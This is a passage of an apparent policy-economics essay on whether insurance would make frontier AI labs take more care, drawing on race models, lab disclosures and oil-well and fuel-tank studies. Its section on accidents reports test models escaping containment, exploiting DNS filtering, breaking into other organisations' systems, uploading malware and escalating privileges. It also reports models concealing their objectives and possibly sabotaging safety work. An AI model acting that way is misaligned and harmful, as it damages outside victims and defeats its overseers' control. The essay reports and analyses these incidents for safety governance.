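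Gan then removes the causes of the race one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk. Gan's figures imply that making each lab count all the danger it creates for the other labs would, by itself, close roughly 60% or more of the gap. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, it would close about 80%. So a price on danger can slow a race considerably if it covers everything the labs have at stake, but a $20 billion policy falls far short of that.

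### Safety research that rivals can copy

Suppose a new way to detect dangerous behaviour in models would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of five labs $100 million in expected damages, or $500 million in total. Rivals could copy the method once it was public, and no lab would spend $300 million to save itself $100 million.

An insurer that covered all the losses of all five labs would save $500 million in claims, so it would pay for the research. It would not pay if it insured only one lab. It also would not pay if it insured all five but covered only the first $20 billion of each $50 billion accident, because it would then save only $200 million.

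Safety research consists largely of ideas and software, which economists find spread to competitors more than other assets do. Friedman adds that it is hard to profit from tools that rivals can copy or reverse-engineer. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs do safety research jointly, which would address this problem without an insurer.

The shortage probably doesn't affect all safety research equally. Labs have extensively refined training on human feedback, which makes models more useful as well as safer. Exploratory work, such as the search for AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, is in a worse position. Insurers wouldn't fill this gap either. Trout expects them to support better tests and controls for the models they insure, but not speculative new ways of building AI.

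Insurers can also benefit from one another's spending on safety. If one pays to make a lab safer, a competitor can offer that lab a cheaper policy the next year. This is one reason Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the labs. Under negligence law, however, a single insurer may not want a new safety technique to become standard. Courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so the technique can make every customer who hasn't adopted it look careless.

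### A reputation that all labs share

A serious accident at one lab could turn the public against all of them, as happened to American nuclear companies after Three Mile Island. If the backlash would cost each of five labs $100 billion in market value, a lab deciding whether to take a precaution counts its own $100 billion and ignores the $400 billion its rivals would lose. It can also benefit from the other labs' precautions while taking fewer itself.

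No AI accident on that scale has happened yet, as Trout acknowledges, so the evidence comes from other industries. An accident might even help the other labs if customers moved to them. Each lab would then have a strong reason to avoid an accident of its own, and the labs' shared reputation would matter less.

A liability insurer has no reason to include the $400 billion in its premium, because it pays victims and doesn't compensate rivals for lost sales. Friedman's joint liability would give labs a reason to watch each other, but it also covers only the damages that victims can claim. A mutual insurer would have more reason to count rivals' lost sales, since its owners would be the companies whose reputation was at risk.

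### Expecting the government to step in

Governments find it hard to let an important industry collapse. For the $1 trillion lab in the last section, halving a 0.10% yearly risk of ruin was worth $500 million a year. If its owners think there is a 40% chance that the government would rescue the company and leave their shares intact, the same precaution is worth only $300 million a year to them. A rescue that wiped out the shareholders would not have this effect. Emergency teams, relief payments to victims and generous public contracts can also spare a company some of the cost of an accident it causes.

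Trout thinks a government rescue of an AI lab is becoming more plausible as American administrations of both parties treat AI as vital to national security and the economy. But evidence about what governments might do doesn't show whether any lab takes more risks because it expects help. Trout also points out that the more we expect an accident to bring harsh regulation, the less we should expect a bailout.

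A $20 billion policy would do little about this, because a trillion-dollar company would need rescuing only if its losses were much larger. The government could charge for its own protection above that limit, but it has a poor record of pricing such protection. The American programme that backs terrorism insurance charges essentially flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the programme has made the insurers themselves less careful than those under similar programmes in other rich countries.

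### Overconfidence and the unilateralist's curse

A lab that wrongly believes its system is safe will take too little care, however much it has to lose. Even if most labs judge the danger correctly, one mistaken lab may cause a catastrophe.

Suppose five well-meaning labs could each release a system that is too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten labs, it is 65%. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. If three of the five labs had to agree before anyone could release the system, the chance would fall below 1%.

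Real labs share methods and read the same research, so their mistakes are correlated. This makes it more likely that a majority goes wrong together and less likely that only one lab does.

A lab can think AI is dangerous and still be overconfident about how much safer it is than its rivals. Tan adds this belief to the race model and finds that it increases the advantage of launching first by the cost of a disaster, D, multiplied by the difference between the two safety probabilities. If a lab believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, a potential $1 trillion disaster adds $100 billion to the advantage of launching first, and a $5 trillion disaster adds $500 billion. Such a lab therefore hurries more when the potential disaster is larger, and two competing labs can each believe that they are the safer one.

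Research has found that start-up founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and Trout applies this finding to AI. AI lab leaders don't fit the description perfectly. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, according to Friedman. Tan's account seems to fit such leaders better, because it assumes only that they are confident in their own labs.

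Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised but struggle with those nobody has thought of. Although they specialise in rare losses, and European rules require them to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long pandemic lockdowns surprised them. A high premium also does little to correct a confident lab, which can decide that the insurer is too pessimistic, pay the premium and launch.

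An insurer that could block a release would help more. If each release also needed approval from an insurer that was wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a dangerous release by any of the five labs would fall from 41% to about 5%. But this estimate again assumes that mistakes are independent, and an insurer that relies on the lab's own tests will tend to repeat the lab's errors.

### When competition favours safety

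Labs may also compete on safety. *Operational Agency* (2026) observes that large technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to attract customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a lab that sells its AI model to competing businesses and faces no liability or damage to its reputation. The businesses will still pay the lab for extra safety training because they bear the cost when the model misbehaves.

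Customers' demands for safety can also protect outsiders. If a hospital must compensate patients whom an AI model harms, it will want a safer model, which protects the patients too. But customers can pay only so much compensation, so they have little reason to demand protection against a $5 trillion disaster. And when a model escapes during testing inside the lab, there may be no customer involved.

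A cautious lab might also slow its rivals down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a lab credibly promises slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too. But Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, although a first-mover advantage can still make them deploy too early. So competition doesn't always make labs rush, but a lab has much less reason to wait if it expects to gain a great deal by being first.

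### Conditions of cover

Where the law requires labs to carry insurance, a lab must meet its insurer's conditions no matter how small the premium is. Trout sees this as the main way insurers can affect a race, because they don't care which lab wins and can hold all of them to a minimum standard.

Tan's model shows why requiring a safety certificate before launch can deter a lab more than charging it only if its system proves unsafe. Tan proposes that a lab deposit money before a launch and forfeit it if it launches without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the model's formula, however, the lab loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, so stopping the launch in the example takes a deposit of $700 billion. If the lab is certain to lose the deposit, $140 billion is enough. Any of the leading labs would lose more than that if it lost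 the right to operate.

But an insurer may not want to insist on its conditions. In the example of the month of testing, skipping the test is worth $2 billion to the lab and adds only $200 million to expected claims, so an insurer interested in profit would waive the test for an extra $1 billion. It might refuse if the possible loss were large enough to threaten its own survival, or if it belonged to the other labs, which stand to lose the $2 billion of business. The second possibility is a good argument for a mutual, though its members might also use the conditions to hold back a newcomer, or settle on standards that suit them all.

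The effect of insurance also depends on what the insurer's conditions require. Insurers usually ask for precautions such as sprinklers and inspections, and rarely tell a customer to do business more slowly. In Gan's 75% scenario, making every lab raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would reduce the risk only to 54%, compared with 4% under the common limit on capability research. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

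An insurer could enforce a limit on speed only if it knew what labs were building before they released it. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer a lab can hide its progress, because the lab can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. One insurer with the right to inspect every lab could reduce this problem more than several competing insurers that each see only one lab.

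The conditions would also have to come from someone other than the lab. Large companies often own a captive, a small insurance company that covers only its parent company. Trout expects the biggest AI developers to use captives if the law allows, and a captive would have little reason to impose a delay that its parent didn't want.

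## What the labs spend, do and disclose

The view that insurance would add little rests on the premise that large labs already invest heavily in safety. They clearly do in absolute terms, but the share of their resources that goes to safety is much harder to determine, and even a large share would not show that they do enough.

### What the spending figures cover

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying the risks of AI, addressing them and informing the public about them. The essay gives no figure, and any figure would depend on what counts as safety work. Training on human feedback, for example, also has commercial benefits, and a lab has to protect its computers from thieves whether or not it worries about catastrophes.

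In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to that amount.

A more recent figure of 20% applies only to OpenAI's riskiest work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work, which OpenAI says it won't bill to customers. If that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would use about 2% of the total.

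The best recent staffing figure is from the Beijing news site 千龙网, whose article *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. That is just under 3% of the 5,300 people the company employed in September. The engineers joined existing teams, so the figure doesn't measure how many people work on safety there. Customers also want security and reliability, so safety may not have been the only reason for the move.

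None of these figures is a share of a research budget, so Gan had to assume a share when modelling the race, and started from 5% of a lab's computing power.

Money may not be the main limit on safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who read Anthropic's prospectus closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has spent very little of the $141 billion it has raised. Computing power is scarcer. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September because it was running short of computing power. Safety monitoring therefore competes with paying customers for the same chips. The largest sacrifice is probably time, which doesn't appear in a safety budget, so a lab could spend billions on safety research and still refuse to hold back a model for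 a month.

### Why a large total may still be too small

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion can delay its next model by six weeks at a time, and each delay costs it $2.5 billion in profit. During the first six weeks its engineers fix the obvious problems, which reduces the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.20 percentage points. Another six weeks reduces it by 0.10 points, and a further six by 0.04. (The numbers are again for illustration.)

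| Delay | Cost to the lab | Value to the lab | Value to the lab with a perfectly priced $20 billion policy | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six weeks | $2.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $3.04 billion | $10 billion |
| Second six weeks | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.52 billion | $5 billion |
| Third six weeks | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.61 billion | $2 billion |

The lab delays once, and an observer would correctly conclude that it gave up $2.5 billion for safety. But the lab turns down the second delay, which would be worth twice its cost to society, and the insurance policy doesn't change that decision.

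The precautions that labs take can show that their incentives are strong, but to judge whether those incentives are strong enough, we need to know which precautions they turn down. Outsiders rarely hear about these, so most of what we can learn about them comes indirectly, from accidents, what employees say, and what the labs ask governments to require of everyone.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused training twice in the second half of 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and had put its largest training run on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Under new rules that came with the pause, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated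 monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards now in force. Models in training have no live internet access, and OpenAI constantly uses its strongest models to search for ways out of the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

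OpenAI wants these reviews to become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star". The review is therefore a real requirement, but a less demanding one than a nuclear plant has to meet.

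Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary care, because no accident forced it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move people into security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

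A six-week delay is long in this industry. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a typical lead is three months, Anthropic risked losing half of one. Amodei recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had earlier held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was.

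A purely self-interested company might have made the same choice in November, though. One aim of the delay was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among the most valuable things Anthropic owns. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price can move for many reasons. This fits the first position well, since self-interest seems to have led to a large and costly precaution without any help from an insurer. That precaution corresponds to the first six weeks in the table.

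### Published frameworks

Both companies also publish the rules they intend to follow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the company calls it a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). It now comes with a policy that bars retaliation against staff who report breaches.

Alongside the policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates, and it has met at least one of them early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic, which set the test and judged the result itself, had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027 but finished in October 2026.

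A lab can also change its own rules whenever it likes. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent changes may well be sensible when the technology moves this fast, because a framework that nobody updates can go out of date. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Most of it still dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

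The law requires some of this documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the European Union's AI Act and uses that law's thresholds for computing power. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Only documents like the Preparedness Framework are evidence of what a lab would do without regulation.

### The accidents behind the pauses

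OpenAI's August pause followed an accident in July. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

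*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security upgrades proved insufficient. On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task tried to reach a search engine and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, the look-ups that turn a web address into a computer's location, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The training already penalised such escapes. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than July's, but it abandoned the training run for good, according to 千龙网.

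OpenAI's response was slower than the August rules seem to allow. Its monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, but the agent ran for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Either the reviewers first took the alert for a false alarm or the rule didn't work in practice. The 35-second shutdown would fix only the mechanical part of this problem, because a person still has to order it.

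Anthropic said in August that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. But it had also had accidents. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes. An outside testing partner had set up the network isolation incorrectly, so models that should have been attacking practice targets could reach the real internet. One model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code.

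By October, Anthropic was telling investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such tests. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case, in which a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to evade oversight.

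Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic deserves credit for searching its own records and reporting what it found. Victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about, so liability could work in these cases only because the lab chose to disclose the break-ins.

The reported damage from these accidents was tiny compared with a catastrophe, and either lab could easily have paid for it. In Shavell's model, a company whose assets far exceed the possible damages has the full financial incentive to prevent an accident, yet the accidents still happened. Some accidents happen even with the right amount of care, but two escapes at the same company within three months, with a security upgrade in between, look more like the result of haste or overconfidence than of a calculation that the company could never pay.

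A policy that only added to the money at stake would therefore have done little to prevent them. An insurer's inspection might have done more, because incomplete DNS filtering and a badly configured network are ordinary engineering faults, and an outside engineer with a checklist could conceivably have found either one. But OpenAI had just tested and hardened its own containment and still missed the gap, so it isn't obvious that an insurer would have done better.

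### What Anthropic told its investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best models. It adds that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" corresponding safety measures.

The company also warns that it may become less able to tell what its models are doing. The models write a large and growing share of its code and carry out more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) could sabotage the work meant to make it safe. They have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan 2026) quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure how well aligned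 its models are "may decline as a result". An insurer would need some such measurement to charge safer labs less.

The online publication The State of AI argues that for years Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, and that doing so even helped set it apart from competitors. There is more reason to take the warnings in a prospectus seriously, because investors can sue over misleading statements, but the threat of lawsuits also leads companies to list even remote risks.

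Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus errs in the opposite direction, playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wants to look normal to investors. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later, the company delayed its next model by six weeks on its own initiative. That may not be the kind of slowdown Mowshowitz had in mind, but it suggests that a prospectus is an unreliable guide to how a lab will behave, even when an expert reads it.

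According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is also what Amodei most wants to slow down. Caution here would mean giving up what Anthropic expects to compete on, so it is a much harder test of the company's carefulness than fixing 18,000 security issues. The independent trust that elects most of the board might insist on caution anyway, but Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

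### Judgments from outside and inside

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published the most detailed outside assessment in October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also saw some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

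METR's conclusion is an expert judgment about one part of one company's report, and it isn't direct evidence about other labs. Even so, it is a problem for the first position. If a lab is safe mainly because its models are still limited, its low risk is poor evidence that its incentives are working, and the risk will rise as the models improve. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

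Some people inside the labs are worried too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected, so we can't infer from the letter what share of employees agree. They also didn't accuse any particular lab of carelessness. But they have careers and often shares in the companies that would have to slow down, which makes their request harder to dismiss than the same request from outside critics.

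Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had found those models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Such a report can't establish how many employees held these views, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. The labs' replies fit the premise that they take safety seriously. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back, though it added that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

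Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and has since resigned, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, as The State of AI recounts. This is one person's impression after a short stay, but it fits both sides. It describes the difference between a lab's overall concern for safety and what it does when one more precaution would mean losing ground to competitors.

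Surveys like the one Trout cites cover more people but give less direct evidence about the labs. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences whether society should give safety research more priority. The share who said yes rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. About 15% of those invited answered the 2023 survey. Most respondents didn't work at a frontier lab, and they all answered before the pauses, monitoring systems and accidents of 2026. The survey is decent evidence that the field as a whole neglected safety three years ago, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI spends too little now.

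### What the labs ask governments to do

The leading labs have been asking for laws that require them to be careful, though a lab that already had every reason to be careful would gain little from such a law. In June 2026, Amodei called for compulsory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole.

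Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a speed limit under which labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. This is a rare visible example of a lab turning down a precaution. The difference of 46 to 76 days is roughly the extra caution that Amodei recommends for all labs but won't yet impose on his own.

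The gap may have other causes. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and may lengthen them, and a wait does less for the world's safety if rivals don't wait too. But competition causes both the fear of falling behind and the reduced benefit of waiting alone, and an insurer could counter it only by making the longer wait a condition of cover for every lab.

OpenAI too implied that present incentives aren't good enough when it asked in October for both joint action by the labs and "government interventions that shift incentives". It also wants governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. Sam Altman had already talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs, but an agreement looked difficult, according to Siddiqui.

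Amodei also believes that competition can encourage safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few people have mentioned it. He calls this a race to the top. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce. It should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about. They may ask about a published safety policy, but probably not about DNS filtering.

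Labs may also have self-interested reasons to ask for regulation, since rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

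Still, this is unlikely to be only a ploy. Lawfare notes that in an earlier essay, Amodei generally reserves government action for cases where the market fails, such as when labs have no clear business reason to disclose information about training. The laws he proposes can therefore be read as a list of the places where he thinks labs' self-interest isn't enough.

The labs disagree about liability, which is a separate question from whether they want safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters costing $500 million or more, and would have let the state sue those that didn't. Anthropic at first wanted the bill to rely less on penalties before any harm had happened and more on liability afterwards. It proposed that the quality of a company's safety plan should help decide whether the company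 had been careful. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal, and the governor vetoed it.

In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters such as the death of 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The bill would protect a developer as long as it hadn't caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. Anthropic opposed the bill.

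The fear of paying damages presumably influences what labs do, since OpenAI would have little reason to support the shield if liability didn't affect it. Its support doesn't prove that it wants to be careless, because even a careful company might fear years of lawsuits over a crime that someone else committed with its model.

The shield would weaken labs' incentive to prevent the losses for which the first position is strongest. Under a law like the Illinois bill, a lab that was merely negligent in causing the earlier $50 billion accident would pay nothing. Halving the risk would no longer save the lab $25 million a year in damages, and would only reduce what it might lose in customers and reputation. Weil and Arnold's warning implies that compulsory insurance couldn't restore the lost incentive.

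## Natural experiments: do companies take more care when they must be able to pay?

A law like the Illinois bill would change how much a lab has to pay for a catastrophe, and researchers could then check whether the lab became less careful. Nobody has been able to test this for AI yet. In other industries, legislators and judges have made such changes for some companies but not others, or for different companies at different times. Economists call this a natural experiment, and they use the unaffected companies to estimate roughly what would have happened without the change.

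A company that suddenly has to pay for more of the harm it causes can take more care, do less of the dangerous work, or leave the industry. All three responses reduce accidents. But a large lab could easily afford premiums that would put a small company out of business, so the studies are most useful for AI where they separate greater care from the other two responses.

### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

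Companies are supposed to plug oil and gas wells that no longer produce, because open wells can pollute groundwater. If a company goes bankrupt first, it leaves behind an orphan well, and the state may have to pay to plug it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to hold a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or a bank to pay the state if the producer doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price of each bond according to the driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

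Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the change using state records on thousands of producers. Each company had to meet the requirement when its yearly licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months and companies couldn't change them, so in any month of that year Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar companies that didn't yet. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives the share of companies that left the industry each year. The years run from March to February, and the revenue figures are approximate.

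| Company size, by annual revenue | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth (up to $27,000) | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth (up to $86,000) | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth (up to $251,000) | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth (up to $1.05 million) | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth (above $1.05 million) | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The requirement drove out many of the smallest companies and hardly any of the largest. Some of those that left may have been about to close anyway, since unusually few companies left the year after.

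The smaller companies that stayed also shrank. Among the smallest four-fifths, output fell by about 5% when a company came under the requirement. Many gave up drilling sites. Among the smallest three-fifths, 15.6% of leases passed to another company that year, compared with 9.0% in the years before and after. Most of the lost production went to larger companies with better environmental records.

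Environmental harm fell by much more than the 5% drop in production can explain. Among the smallest four-fifths of companies, those leaving the industry orphaned 76% fewer wells per lease than before the law, and violations of water-protection rules fell by 33%. Not all of this improvement came from extra care, because many of the companies with the worst records had gone. The companies that closed after the law had also managed to get a bond first, so they were probably in better financial shape than those that closed before it.

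Large companies barely changed. The American Economic Association reports no meaningful shift in their violations, and Boomhower's estimate for their orphan wells is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They had less room to improve because they had been leaving about 2 orphan wells per 100 leases when they closed, compared with 9 for smaller companies. Shavell's model predicts this for companies that can already pay. But these companies could be far smaller than Anthropic, whose revenue is tens of thousands of times the $1.05 million that put a Texas producer in the top fifth.

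Of the outcomes studied, the closest to a catastrophe is a blowout, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control. Deepwater Horizon was a much larger blowout. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69% after the law passed, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The margin of error on the second estimate runs from almost no reduction to almost complete elimination.

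Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies, so the blowout figures aren't broken down by company size. But if the true fall was about half and only small companies responded, small companies must have caused at least half of all blowouts beforehand. If they caused fewer, either some large companies became more careful too or something besides the bonds contributed to the fall. Another regulation is an unlikely cause, because Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas changed in 2001 and 2002 and found that they were mostly procedural.

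### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

A study of fuel tanks compares flat premiums with premiums based on risk. From the late 1980s, US federal rules required petrol stations and other tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that provided this cover for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank per year, and raised most of the money through a fuel tax. When Michigan's fund became insolvent, the state closed it to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher tax, and Indiana kept its own.

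Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, Zurich's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who chose a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in today's money, and paid at most about $3,000 extra for the tank, so the savings on premiums alone justified the precaution. By contrast, in the earlier example of a lab facing a $5 trillion disaster, the saving on a $20 billion policy would pay for less than 1% of the safety programme.

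*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records on about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | −60.6% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46.2% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49.0% |

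Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks, but they fell most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented about 3,200 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

Their estimate assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by as many percentage points as Illinois's did. But Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If it would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks. That is still a large effect, although the estimate depends on one state's change of policy.

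The share of sites in use fell by about the same amount in both states, 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois, so extra closures don't explain the difference. Among the sites still operating, the yearly leak rate fell by 3 percentage points in Michigan and by just over 1 in Illinois. Owners in Michigan probably replaced and maintained their tanks more carefully, though more of the state's leakiest sites may also have closed.

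Many tank owners were small businesses, for which cleaning up a bad leak could cost more than the station would ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that fines don't work well on such owners because the owners can escape paying by going bankrupt. Large fuel companies could go without insurance if they passed a strict financial test. The comparison between states counts leaks by site, so it doesn't show whether large owners became more careful.

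The study also compares one kind of insurance with another. Supporters of AI insurance hope for Trout's net regulatory effect, which is an improvement over having no insurance, but Michigan's tank owners already had cheap cover that gave them very little reason to prevent leaks. The results are good evidence that risk-priced premiums work better than flat ones, but much weaker evidence that an uninsured lab would become safer by insuring. They also support the worry that a flat premium would make such a lab less careful.

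### When parent companies no longer have to pay

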